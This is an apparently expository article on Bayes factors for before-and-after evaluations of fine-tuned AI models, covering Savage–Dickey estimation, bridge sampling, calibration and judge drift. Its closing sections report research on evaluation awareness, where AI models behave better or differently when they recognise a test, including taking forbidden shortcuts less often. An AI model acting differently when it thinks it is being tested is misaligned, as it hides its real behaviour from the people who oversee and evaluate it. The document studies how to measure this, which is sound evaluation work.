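The Bayes factor still exists, and Wu, Jongerling and Mulder (2026), in *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Additive Gaussian Process*, recover it in two ways. In one, they replace the point with a small interval next to it and divide the interval's posterior probability by its prior probability. Both probabilities are positive, and they prove, using l'Hôpital's rule for limits of the form 0/0, that the quotient approaches the Bayes factor as the interval shrinks. In practice they stop at a width of 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a small effect, because very few posterior draws fall in a narrower interval.

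Their other method starts from an ordinary prior, for which the ratio works, and adjusts the result:

BF10 (new prior) = BF10 (ordinary prior) × average of [new prior density / ordinary prior density]

with the average taken over the posterior from the ordinary prior. For Llama-2-7B, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.73 points gives a BF10 of 0.43. The average is 0.18, because most of the posterior lies close to zero, where the new prior has little density. The product is 0.078, and its inverse is the BF01 of 13. The analyst needs to fit the statistical model only once.

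A non-local prior gives extra support to "no change" because it leaves small changes out of the full model. A real change of half a point would usually count in favour of the null. Such a prior therefore suits a developer who would ignore a change that small, but it could mislead one who cares about it.

### Reporting an interval instead

Widening τ from 3 points to 10 hardly affects the estimate for Llama-2-7B. The 95% posterior interval goes from (−1.7, +0.9) to (−1.8, +0.9), and the probability of a change within one point falls from 0.80 to 0.78. But BF01 for a change of exactly zero rises from 3.8 to 12, and the Bayes factor for a change within one point against a larger one rises from 11 to 42. An analyst who cannot defend a particular τ therefore has good reason to report the interval and leave out the Bayes factor.

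*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) estimates each AI model's success rate with a posterior mean and a credible interval, and declares a winner only if the intervals do not overlap. This rule is strict, because two 95% intervals of equal width separate only when the difference exceeds about 2.8 standard errors, whereas a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero at about 2. When the intervals overlap, the rule also doesn't show whether the rates are close or there are too few data. For a before-and-after comparison, the interval for the difference is more useful, and its width shows which is the case.

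Kamary, Mengersen and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian hypothesis testing as a mixture estimation model*, turn the test into an estimation problem. They treat each observation as coming from one hypothesis with probability α and from the other with probability 1 − α, and then estimate α. A posterior for α near 1 favours the first hypothesis, and one near 0 favours the second. The posterior's width shows how uncertain the comparison is. Analysts need no prior odds or marginal likelihoods, and they can use improper priors on parameters that mean the same thing under both hypotheses. Kamary and colleagues suggest simulating data from each hypothesis to see how close to 0 or 1 the posterior should be at a given sample size.

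The proposal does not work for toxicity counts. If a share α of the fine-tuned model's outputs keeps the old rate and the rest has a rate that differs by δ, the overall change is (1 − α)δ. A change of 2 points in half the outputs produces the same counts as a change of 1 point in all of them, so only the priors can separate α from δ. The proposal might work with richer data, such as the judge's raw scores, but α would still measure the share of outputs that follows the old pattern, not whether the average changed.

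Berger and Delampady argue against reporting only an interval, because an interval treats zero like any other value and so leaves out whatever made zero special. They show that when zero is at the edge of a 95% interval, the evidence against it is at most about 2.5 to 1, for any prior that is symmetric about zero and never increases away from it. Rejecting "no change" because zero falls just outside the interval would overstate the evidence. They recommend reporting a Bayes factor for the evidence about zero and an interval for the size of the change.

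Their argument applies only when people had a real reason to expect a value close to zero, not when researchers state that hypothesis merely for convenience. A developer may well believe that a small update to fix a formatting fault left toxicity unchanged. But fine-tuning on Dolly raised toxicity in five of six AI models, so there is no special reason to expect no change in that case, and the interval is the more useful result.

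### Setting τ from earlier runs

When a Bayes factor does make sense, earlier fine-tuning runs can supply τ. The developer needs the measured change d and its standard error s from each run. Part of each measured change is sampling noise, so a simple estimate subtracts it:

τ² = average of (d² − s²)

The other five AI models that Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned on Dolly can serve as earlier runs for Llama-2-7B. Their toxicity rates rose by 2.5 to 7.7 points, which gives a τ of about 4.7 points and a BF01 of 5.8.

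A sensible check is to repeat the analysis with narrower and wider priors. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a survey experiment with 815 people. They found Bayes factors favouring no effect for many of their outcomes, then reran the analysis with half and one and a half times the prior width. They also state that such evidence does not show that an effect is exactly zero. For Llama-2-7B, the same check gives Bayes factors of 3.0 and 8.6, so the support for "no change" is moderate across the range.

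All five earlier changes were rises, but a prior centred on zero gives rises and falls equal probability. A prior centred on their average of 4.4 points, with a standard deviation of 2.2, gives a BF01 of about 25. This compares "no change" with "a rise like the others", so it shows that Llama-2-7B did not have a similar rise, but it is much weaker evidence about whether there was a small fall.

Five runs on one dataset are weak evidence for setting a prior. Published studies of emergent misalignment use harmful training data chosen to produce large changes, so a τ taken from them would be too wide for routine fine-tuning and would inflate the support for "no change". Their benign control runs are a better guide, and a developer's own records are better still if they cover the same behavioural metric and similar amounts of training. Where base rates differ a lot, changes in log odds will probably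 carry over better than changes in percentage points.

Hariri and colleagues suggest another use of past results, which is to treat the base model's outputs as prior data for the fine-tuned model. They propose this for ranking AI models with fewer trials. In a test for change it would be circular, because it assumes that the two models behave alike. For Llama-2-7B, adding the base model's 2,400 outputs to the fine-tuned model's 2,400 would halve the estimated change.

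## Estimating the ratio from posterior samples

The comparison of two rates has a closed form, but most realistic statistical models do not. If a statistical model has a separate effect for each of 2,400 prompts, its marginal likelihood is an integral over thousands of parameters. Analysts usually fit such models with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an algorithm that moves from one set of parameter values to another and spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each set of values it visits is one draw from the posterior.

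An analyst computes the Savage–Dickey ratio for the average change β by fitting the full model, estimating the posterior density at β = 0 from the draws of β, and dividing it by the prior density there. The prior density usually comes from a formula. The posterior density is harder to get because the fit produces a list of draws rather than a curve. The crudest method takes the share of draws in a narrow window around zero and divides it by the window's width. A kernel estimate places a small smooth bump on every draw and adds them up. A logspline estimate joins polynomial pieces into a smooth curve for the logarithm of the density. An analyst can also fit a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the draws.

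### Too few draws near zero

The toxicity counts are a useful test because the exact answers are known. The table is for uniform priors on both rates and 20,000 independent draws of the difference δ.

| AI model | Exact Bayes factor | From a fitted normal curve | Expected draws within 0.1 points of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | BF01 = 48 | BF01 = 48 | 1,900 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | BF10 = 35 | BF10 = 33 | 1 |
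| Gemma-2-2B-IT | BF10 ≈ 10^25 | BF10 ≈ 10^22 | 0 |

For Llama-2-7B, any reasonable method works. With 1,900 draws in the window, even simple counting has a typical error of about 2%.

For Phi-3.5-mini, counting draws is close to useless. One draw in the window gives a BF10 of 40, two give 20, and none, which would happen in about three runs out of ten, gives infinity. Widening the window to half a point either side captures about 17 draws and steadies the estimate, but BF10 falls to about 11. This is because the posterior density rises steeply towards the observed change of 2.5 points, so the wider window includes many draws from where the density is higher than at zero. Kernel estimates involve the same trade-off in the choice of kernel width.

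For Gemma-2-2B, an analyst would need more than 10^27 posterior draws to expect one within a tenth of a point of zero. Any estimate from 20,000 draws therefore extrapolates from the shape of the posterior around a rise of 5.4 points. The fitted normal curve puts zero about 10.5 standard deviations from its mean. The true posterior has a slightly thinner tail on that side, which makes no visible difference near the peak but changes the density at zero by a factor of more than a thousand. The conclusion is the same either way, but if a developer ranked several behaviours by Bayes factors this large, approximation error could determine the order.

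Morey and colleagues measured these errors for a one-sample t-test, where numerical integration gives a nearly exact Bayes factor. They used 60 results ranging from no effect to a very strong one, with sample sizes of 16 and 256. As the evidence for an effect grew, the logspline estimate became biased towards the null, by a factor of more than 10,000 in the worst cases with 100 draws. With 10,000 draws, the error still reached a factor of 1,000, and the method doesn't measure how large the error is. The normal curve was much more accurate, though it was also biased towards the null when the sample size was small.

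Testing several parameters at once makes the shortage of draws near zero worse. If one draw in 100 falls near zero for each of three unrelated parameters, only one in a million falls near zero for all three. A developer who tests whether toxicity stayed the same on every group of prompts would run into this problem.

A different error, which more draws would not fix, arises if the draws come from an approximate posterior that is too narrow. *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* describes a fast approximation whose standard deviations were about 30% too small. The approximation exaggerated the support for zero when the posterior peaked near zero and understated it otherwise. The Bayes factors were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4, but one in twenty was wrong by a factor of 5.5 or more.

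### Averaging conditional densities

Morey and colleagues recommend a method that also uses the draws of the nuisance parameters. If the analyst has a formula for the posterior density of the tested parameter θ given the nuisance parameters ψ, the density at the null value is approximately

p(θ₀ | data) ≈ (1/T) × Σ p(θ₀ | ψ_t, data)

where ψ_t is draw number t of the nuisance parameters and T is the number of draws. Every draw contributes to the average, including those in which θ is far from θ₀. In the t-test, this method showed no bias, and with 100 draws it was nearly as accurate as the normal curve with 10,000.

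The formula must include its normalising constant, which limits the choice of priors. Marin and Robert found a suitable formula for probit regression, which is similar to logistic regression, by adding a hidden continuous variable for each yes/no observation. Given those variables, the tested coefficient has a normal posterior. An analyst could do the same with a probit version of the hierarchical statistical model for toxicity.

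With the simple counts, the nuisance parameter is θ_B, and the conditional density of "no change" is the posterior density of θ_F at the drawn value of θ_B. For Phi-3.5-mini, averaging this density over 20,000 draws gives the Bayes factor with a typical error of about 6%, much smaller than the error from counting. The method fails badly for Gemma-2-2B because the two rates could be equal only if both were near 3.3%, and 20,000 draws of θ_B would hardly ever include a value above 1.6%. A typical run would give a BF10 of around 10^42, which is far too large rather than too small. The method is still technically unbiased, because an extremely rare run would err enormously in the other direction.

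### Bridge sampling

Bridge sampling avoids the need for draws near the null value by estimating the marginal likelihood of each statistical model separately. As Gronau, Singmann and Wagenmakers (2017), in *bridgesampling*, explain, it combines draws from the posterior with draws from a proposal distribution g, whose density is known exactly. A common choice for g is a normal distribution with the same means and correlations as the posterior. The estimate uses the identity

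p(data) = E_g[ h(θ) p(data | θ) p(θ) ] / E_post[ h(θ) g(θ) ]

where θ now stands for all the parameters and each E is an average over the draws from the distribution in its subscript. The identity holds because the posterior is likelihood times prior divided by p(data), so the two averages contain the same integral and differ only by that factor. The function h, the "bridge", gives most weight to the region where the posterior and the proposal overlap. The software uses half of the posterior draws to fit the proposal and the other half for the estimate, because reusing the same draws can make the marginal likelihood come out too low.

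Bridge sampling requires a separate fit for each statistical model, whereas the Savage–Dickey ratio can test every parameter of the full model from a single fit. It also needs many more draws than ordinary estimation does, and it can fail when the proposal overlaps poorly with the posterior. Gronau and colleagues advise repeating the whole procedure to see how much the answer varies. Newer checks take less computation. *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics* (2025) derives a standard error from the existing draws, and *Overlap, Not Moments* (2026) recomputes the estimate with one block of draws left out at a time.

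### Where the two methods part

Wu and colleagues used bridge sampling to check Savage–Dickey estimates in a regression that allows curved relationships. They tested the size of the curved part relative to the noise. This parameter is zero for a straight line and can't be negative, so the null value lies at the edge of its range. The same would be true in the toxicity evaluation when testing σ_v, the variation between prompts in the effect of fine-tuning. Density estimates are unreliable at an edge. An ordinary kernel estimate gives about half the true density there, because it spreads some of the probability into impossible values.

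Wu and colleagues therefore replaced zero with the interval from 0 to 0.2, as they did for non-local priors. They estimated the interval's posterior probability from a logspline curve because it may contain few or no draws.

Their simulation used four true sizes of curve (0, 1, 2 and 3, from none to large) and samples of 20, 50, 100 and 200 observations, with 50 datasets for each combination. When the relationship was a straight line, the interval method and bridge sampling behaved similarly. When it was curved, they agreed closely up to a BF10 of about 150 (a natural logarithm of about 5). Beyond that, the interval method understated the evidence because the logspline had to extrapolate, though it still favoured the right hypothesis. With 200 observations, the median log Bayes factor from bridge sampling was already past this point for a small curve, at 7.4, and was 59 for a large one.

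An analysis of 434 mothers and their children shows the same pattern with the ordinary Savage–Dickey ratio. In the test for a straight-line relationship between the mother's IQ and the child's test score, the log Bayes factor was 13.25 by Savage–Dickey and 17.62 by bridge sampling. The Bayes factors themselves are about 570,000 and 45 million, so they differ by a factor of about 80. In the other four tests, where the evidence was weak or favoured the null, the two methods differed by at most 0.25 on the log scale.

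This pattern of errors is fairly convenient for a developer, because the ratio is most accurate when it supports "no change", which an ordinary significance test cannot establish, and becomes inaccurate when the evidence for a change is already overwhelming. The ratio can also save a lot of time. In a study of 442 diabetes patients with nine predictors, one fit took about four hours, and bridge sampling would have needed 19 fits to run all the tests.

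### Checking Bayes factors by simulation

Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, distinguish stable estimates from accurate ones. To test stability, they analysed one simulated dataset 100 times, changing only the random draws. When the true effect was far from zero, the Savage–Dickey estimates varied widely, while bridge sampling with 10,000 iterations was quite stable. The Savage–Dickey estimates were much more stable when the true effect was zero.

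To test accuracy, they used simulation-based calibration. They chose the null or the full model at random with equal probability, drew parameters from that model's prior, simulated a dataset and computed the Bayes factor. Over many repetitions, the average posterior probability of the full model should be 50%. Across 500 simulated datasets, it was 49.9% with bridge sampling and did not differ detectably from 50% with the Savage–Dickey ratio. One bridge-sampling run failed to converge and produced an invalid, negative Bayes factor.

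The check also detected a mistake in the statistical model. The simulated subjects differed in how strongly they responded to the experimental condition. When Schad and colleagues analysed the data as if everyone responded alike, the average probability of an effect rose to 58.6% with either method. The same mistake is easy to make in evaluations with repeated outputs per prompt, because leaving out σ_v means assuming that fine-tuning affected every prompt equally.

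An analysis can pass this check even when its Bayes factors are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average and a BF10 of 10^22 gives almost the same probability as one of 10^25. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) describes a stricter requirement. Among the datasets for which the analysis gives the full model a probability of, say, 80%, the full model should be true in 80%.

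The simulated data may also look nothing like the real data. Under uniform priors, few simulated evaluations would have two toxicity rates near 6%, so a fault that appears only at low rates could go unnoticed. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for posterior estimates by drawing the simulated parameters from the posterior instead of the prior.

### A checking routine

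A full calibration study can take days of computing, and Schad and colleagues suggest doing one for a whole research programme instead of for every analysis. A developer can run a shorter set of checks each time.

The easiest check is to fit the full model without the data. The posterior is then the same as the prior, so the estimated ratio should be 1. If two rates have uniform priors, the prior on their difference is triangular, and a kernel estimate with a common default setting gives about 0.96 because it rounds off the peak. That error is harmless, but a result near 0.5 would mean that the tested value is at the edge of the prior's range. If the density estimate keeps rising as the kernels get narrower, the prior density may be infinite at the tested value, as it is at zero for the difference between two rates with Jeffreys priors.

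The developer should then repeat the real analysis with different random seeds, and with more draws if the answers disagree. Repetition reveals noise but not bias, since a logspline estimate can be wrong by a similar factor every time. To check for bias, the developer needs a second method, such as bridge sampling or, for a quick check, a fitted normal curve. If the methods agree that BF10 exceeds 100 but disagree about by how much, reporting "above 100" is more honest than giving a precise figure.

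Finally, the developer can simulate evaluations in which nothing changed, using the same numbers of prompts and outputs as the real one. If the common rate is drawn from the null model's prior, a correct BF10 averages 1 over these datasets, so it can exceed 10 in at most a tenth of them. The simulations also show how much evidence an evaluation of that size can give. With 2,400 prompts, toxicity rates near 6% and a prior spread of 3 points, about 64% of evaluations with no change would give a BF01 above 3, and about 2% would give a BF10 above 3. With 240 prompts, BF01 could never exceed 3, because even identical observed rates give only 1.7.

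## When the data cannot separate a change in the system from another change

A Savage–Dickey analysis can pass every one of these simulation checks even if the data contain no information about the tested parameter. The checks show whether the Bayes factor is right for a given statistical model and its priors. They don't show whether any amount of data could answer the developer's question. That depends on whether the tested parameter is identifiable in the full model. (A parameter that the data can determine in general, but not when the null hypothesis is true, causes different problems.)

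### A change on prompts that nobody tested

Suppose a developer measures toxicity before and after fine-tuning on English prompts only, although some users write in German. Let δ be the change in the toxicity rate on English prompts and γ the change on German ones. The English outputs are equally probable whatever γ is, so γ has no effect on the likelihood:

p(data | δ, γ) = p(data | δ)

If γ is independent of the other parameters in the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior. The two densities at γ = 0 are then equal, so the Savage–Dickey ratio is exactly 1, however many prompts the developer used.

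This Bayes factor is correct. Dickey's condition holds, and the null and full models have the same marginal likelihood because they make the same predictions about English outputs. *Does adding an unconstrained parameter change the Bayesian evidence?* derives the same result from the Savage–Dickey ratio and concludes that such a parameter has no effect on the inference or on how to interpret the data. That is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether an extra parameter will spoil a comparison, but a developer who cares about γ itself learns nothing from it.

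A ratio of 1 can also occur when the design is informative but the result is indecisive, as in the paired comparison, where the 32 disagreements split 21 to 11. More prompts would probably resolve that comparison, but they would never help here if they were all in English. The same problem can arise with test settings. If Kaplan had tested his medical-advice model only with reasoning switched on, the 30-point gap that appeared with reasoning off would have been like γ, a parameter his data could not inform.

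The ratio can move away from 1 if the prior links the two changes. Suppose δ and γ each have a normal prior centred on zero with a spread τ of 5 percentage points, and the developer expects them to be similar, with a correlation r of 0.8. The English evaluation is so large that it measures δ as exactly d. For the hypothesis γ = 0, the ratio is

BF01 = [1 / √(1 − r²)] × exp[−r²d² / (2τ²(1 − r²))]

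A 10-point rise in English gives a BF10 of 21 for a change in German, even though the data contain no German outputs. With a correlation of 0.5, the same rise gives a BF10 of only 1.7.

Even the Bayes factor of 21 depends on which null model the developer intends. Under the linked prior, a large δ is less plausible when γ = 0, so the plain ratio implies a null model in which the English change has a spread of 3 points instead of 5. A rise of 10 points is very unlikely under that null model. If the intended null model keeps the spread at 5 points, it predicts the English data exactly as well as the full model, and the corrected Bayes factor is 1.

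Generalising from English to German may still be reasonable if earlier fine-tuning runs moved both rates together. For anyone who accepts that correlation, the posterior for γ, with a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 3, is a sensible prediction. But the evidence for the correlation has to come from those earlier runs, because an English evaluation can't test it.

### A shift shared with the judge

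More often, the data say something about the tested parameter without determining it. Suppose the measured toxicity rate rises from 6.25% to 16.25% after fine-tuning, but the developer also switched to a new version of the judge between the two measurements. The observed shift d is the sum of the AI model's change δ and the judge's contribution j:

d = δ + j

More prompts determine the sum more precisely, but they don't help to divide it.

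A Bayes factor for δ = 0 still exists. Let δ and j have independent normal priors centred on zero, with spreads τ and σ_J, and suppose there are so many prompts that the developer knows d exactly. In the null model the whole shift comes from the judge, so d has a normal distribution with variance σ_J². In the full model its variance is τ² + σ_J². Dividing the first density by the second gives

BF01 = √(1 + τ²/σ_J²) × exp[−(d²/2) × τ² / (σ_J²(τ² + σ_J²))]

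This is the formula from Bartoš and Wagenmakers' approximation, with σ_J in place of the standard error s. With a finite number of prompts, s² + σ_J² replaces σ_J². Uncertainty about the judge therefore acts like sampling error that more prompts cannot reduce.

With both spreads at 5 points, a 10-point shift gives a BF10 of 1.9. Changing τ would not help much, since no normal prior for δ centred on zero can raise BF10 above 2.2. If the measured rates are identical, BF01 is 1.4, the strongest support for "no change" that this design can produce. The table shows how BF10 for the 10-point shift depends on the number of prompts and on σ_J, with τ at 5 points.

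| Prompts per AI model | Judge unchanged | σ_J = 2 points | σ_J = 3 points | σ_J = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 52 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 2,400 | about 10^25 | 2,400 | 21 | 1.8 |
| 24,000 | over 10^265 | 14,000 | 29 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 18,000 | 31 | 1.9 |

The evidence grows without limit if the judge has not changed, but otherwise levels off at a value that depends on the prior for the judge. Reducing that prior's σ_J from 5 points to 2 turns almost no evidence into overwhelming evidence, even with the same outputs.

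Support for "no change" is harder to obtain. BF01 cannot exceed √(1 + τ²/σ_J²), so with τ at 5 points, a BF01 of 10 requires the developer to know the judge's contribution to within about half a point. For Llama-2-7B with τ at 3 points, switching to a judge with a σ_J of 2 points would have lowered BF01 from 3.8 to 1.7, and more prompts could not have raised it above 1.8.

If the measured rate really moved by 10 points, the data rule out the hypothesis that δ and j are both zero. The developer can then be certain that something changed without knowing whether it was the AI model.

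### Sensitivity and specificity

For yes/no scores, two error rates describe the judge. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of toxic outputs that it marks as toxic, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless outputs that it marks as harmless. If the true toxicity rate is θ, the measured rate q is

q = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

A before-and-after comparison that uses a different judge each time gives two measured rates but has six unknowns: the true rate, the judge's sensitivity and the judge's specificity, each before and after. If the true rate is 5% both times and both judges have a sensitivity of 90%, a fall in specificity from 98.2% to 87.6% would produce the whole rise in the measured rate from 6.25% to 16.25%.

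For rare behaviours, specificity matters much more than sensitivity, because nearly all outputs are harmless. At a true rate of 5%, a one-point fall in specificity adds 0.95 points to the measured rate, whereas a one-point fall in sensitivity removes only 0.05. A rise of less than half a point in specificity would have been enough to cause Llama-2-7B's drop from 150 toxic outputs to 140. Gemma-2-2B-IT's rise from 0.6% to 6.0% would have required specificity to fall by more than five points.

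An imperfect judge does not cause this problem if its error rates stay the same. The measured change is then

q_F − q_B = (Se + Sp − 1) × δ

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the judge shrinks every change by 12%, but the measured change is zero only when δ is zero. The developer can test the null hypothesis without knowing either error rate, as long as the judge does better than chance.

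Keeping the same judge usually keeps its error rates the same, but fine-tuning can change the length or tone of an AI model's answers, and a classifier may make more mistakes on the new style. Treating δ as identifiable in the study by Hawkins and colleagues therefore assumes that their classifier was equally accurate before and after fine-tuning on Dolly. People could check this by labelling some outputs from both models.

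Human labels also help when the judge has changed. If people label 500 harmless outputs for each judge, and both judges have a specificity near 98%, the standard error of the difference in specificity is about 0.9 percentage points. This replaces much of the developer's guess about σ_J with a measurement. If the developer has kept the base model's outputs, scoring them again with the new judge is simpler and removes j from the comparison.

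### Li's anchor set

Rescoring helps only if the developer knows that the judge has changed. Many judges are commercial AI models hosted by a provider, which can update them without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system during continuous monitoring of a product.

Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, called anchors. As the system's new outputs arrive, the current judge also rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. Li tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human label, and compares it with the average gap when monitoring began. A judge that has always scored too high therefore raises no alarm unless the gap changes.

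The anchors and their labels never change, so this gap does not depend on the system and can change only if the judge does. The ordinary monitoring scores depend on δ + j and the anchor scores depend on j alone, so together they identify both δ and j if the judge's change affects anchors and new outputs in the same way.

Li runs one alarm on the monitoring scores and another on the anchor gap. Both use a sequential test that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a set limit however often anyone looks at the results. The verdict then depends on the order of the alarms and on a "guard window" of W items:

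- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the system alarm, or no more than W items after it, the verdict is "judge". An anchor alarm with no system alarm also counts as "judge".
- If the system alarm goes off and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the verdict is "system".

The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the monitoring scores, which can set off the system alarm before the anchors have provided enough evidence. The intended verdict is "judge" when both the system and the judge have changed, so that verdict does not rule out a change in the system. It means that the monitoring scores are unreliable until someone recalibrates the judge.

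Li tested the method on about 1,500 assistant answers (HelpSteer2) and about 1,500 summaries (TL;DR). Li simulated 60 streams per condition, each with 1,200 items and any change starting at item 300. The drops in system quality were artificial, but two of the judge changes were real. In one, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most criteria 0.02 to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, Li kept the same judge but gave it a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on the answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 on the summaries.

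With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five items, the method identified the new judge version in all 60 streams of answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, partly because, as Li points out, the system alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge raised them. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams in each collection.

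The stricter prompt was a better test of attribution because it made the system look worse. The table shows the number of streams in which the method wrongly attributed the change to the system. Only the judge changed in half of the 120 streams on each collection, and system quality also dropped in the other half.

| Guard window W | Answers: system wrongly blamed | Summaries: system wrongly blamed |
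|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The summaries gave better results because the prompt lowered their scores more, so the anchor alarm went off sooner. (The abstract gives the perfect result as 240 out of 240, but the table of results covers 120 streams.) When only the system had changed, the method correctly identified this in 41 of 60 streams of answers and 56 of 60 streams of summaries. It wrongly attributed the change to the judge in 2 of 60 streams of each type.

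Li also tried a z-test on a rolling window of recent anchor scores, repeated after every new score at the 5% level, which the paper describes as common industry practice. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the answer streams and 67% of the summary streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% of each for Li's anchor alarm. The z-test's 5% error rate applies to a single test, so repeating it hundreds of times makes at least one false alarm much more likely.

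A developer comparing two fixed batches of outputs could use anchors without the sequential tests. Both judges would score the same anchors, and the shift in scores would enter the Bayes factor. Suppose the measured toxicity rate rises by 10 points, both priors have a spread of 5 points, and the anchors measure the shift between judges, j, with a standard error of 1 point. If the anchor scores did not move, BF10 for a change in the AI model rises from 1.9 without anchors to about 10^21. If they rose by 9 points, the Bayes factor favours no change (BF01 = 2.1).

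Both figures are valid only if the judge's shift is the same on the anchors as on the evaluation outputs. Li's method pools the anchors across topics, so it can miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic. Old anchors cannot show whether an unchanged judge wrongly scores outputs in the fine-tuned model's new style, so some of the human labels should be on that model's outputs.

### When an AI model recognises a test

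The judge is not the only thing that can come between behaviour and its measurement. An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and fine-tuning may change how often it does so. Let a be the share of test prompts that the AI model recognises as a test, t its rate of bad behaviour on those prompts, and u its rate when it believes the situation is real. The measured rate is

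q = a × t + (1 − a) × u

Suppose u is 10%, t is 2%, and the base model recognises 20% of the test prompts as tests, so the measured rate is 8.4%. If fine-tuning raises recognition to 70% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 4.4%. If it instead halves u to 5% and leaves recognition at 20%, the measured rate also falls to 4.4%. Users would see an improvement only in the second case, but the test results would look the same in both.

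OpenAI's recent releases show how this affects a finding of no change. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. A Bayes factor on those scores might well favour no change. Yet similar scores could mean that deployed behaviour stayed the same, or that it got worse while greater recognition hid the decline. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

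Recognising a test does not always make an AI model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six AI models in safety evaluations and comparable production situations, and all six had lower success rates in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and naming the correct objective had the opposite effect to naming a wrong one. A single rate t for "recognised tests" is therefore too simple, and a developer can't safely assume which way recognition biases the results.

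*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how much the measured change between two versions can depend on a test's wording. Its small experiment counted how often Anthropic's Claude Fable models took a forbidden shortcut in one test environment, with and without an opening line saying that the environment measured behaviour.

| | Without the line | With the line |
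|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Fall between versions | 23 points | 46 points |

The post calls its results very tentative, and the author picked this line because it had seemed the most informative in earlier tests. Both columns show a fall, so "no change" looks wrong either way, but adding that one line doubles the size of the fall. Neither column shows how often the AI models would take shortcuts in real use, since Fable 5.2 may suspect a test even without the line.

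Measuring how often an AI model recognises tests supplies only part of the missing information, because even an exact value of a in the formula above would leave t and u undetermined. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how much or in which direction it changed the model's behaviour.

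One way to get the missing information is to interfere with the model's recognition of tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic suppressed the internal features linked to this recognition. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model was still at least as aligned as its predecessors. Anthropic concluded that recognition explained only part of the improvement. This way of separating the two changes relies on the suppression having no other effect on behaviour.

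Developers can also make tests more like deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from de-identified production conversations and simulates how a new AI model would behave in them, partly to reduce the distortion from evaluation awareness. If neither the base nor the fine-tuned model recognises the replayed conversations as a test, the measured change is the change in u. A developer who isn't sure of that can put a prior on any remaining distortion, and this prior limits the Bayes factor just as σ_J does.

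### Whether this is a problem for Bayesians

One can argue that non-identification is not a special problem for Bayesian analysis. With proper priors, the posterior and the Bayes factor always exist. When the data contain no information about a parameter, its Bayes factor is 1, as it should be. When the data determine only the sum of two parameters, the posterior divides that sum according to the priors and remains wide, which accurately describes what the developer should believe. For example, after a 10-point shift with both prior spreads at 5 points, the posterior for δ has a mean of 5 points and a 95% interval from −1.9 to 11.9, however many prompts there are.

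The objection is that the data can never correct the priors. If a parameter is identifiable, two analysts who disagree about the typical size of its changes will reach almost the same estimate once they have enough data. Their estimates will never converge if they disagree about the judge, and one could report a BF10 of 1.9 and the other 18,000 from the same unlimited set of outputs. A reader who sees only the 18,000, alongside a sample of millions, would naturally assume that it came from the outputs rather than the prior.

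Both arguments are sound, and they concern different uses of the result. The Bayes factor is a valid summary for someone who accepts the priors, but reporting it as what the evaluation found is misleading without also showing how it depends on σ_J. For the 10-point shift, a developer could write that BF10 exceeds 10 only if σ_J is below about 3.4 points, so that readers can apply their own knowledge of the judge.

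In the 2,400-prompt example, the posterior correlation between δ and j is about −0.97, because any increase in one requires an almost equal decrease in the other. The posterior is a long, narrow ridge, which MCMC algorithms often explore slowly. If both parameters have improper priors that are flat over an infinite range, the ridge never ends and there is no proper posterior.

### A Bayes factor that stops moving

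Comparing the posterior with the prior does not reliably detect the problem. In the judge example, the standard deviation of δ falls from 5 points to 3.5 and its mean moves from 0 to 5, so the data appear informative. Simulation-based calibration doesn't detect the problem either. If the simulated judge changes follow the same prior as the analysis, the Bayes factors are calibrated, even though none of the evaluations could separate δ from j.

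A better check is whether the Bayes factor levels off with more data. When the tested change is identifiable, more prompts keep strengthening the evidence, slowly if the change is zero and eventually much faster if it is not. If the Bayes factor levels off at a finite value, some uncertainty remains that more prompts cannot reduce. A developer can check for this by simulating larger evaluations with the same measured rates or, with the normal formula, by setting the standard error s to zero and leaving σ_J unchanged.

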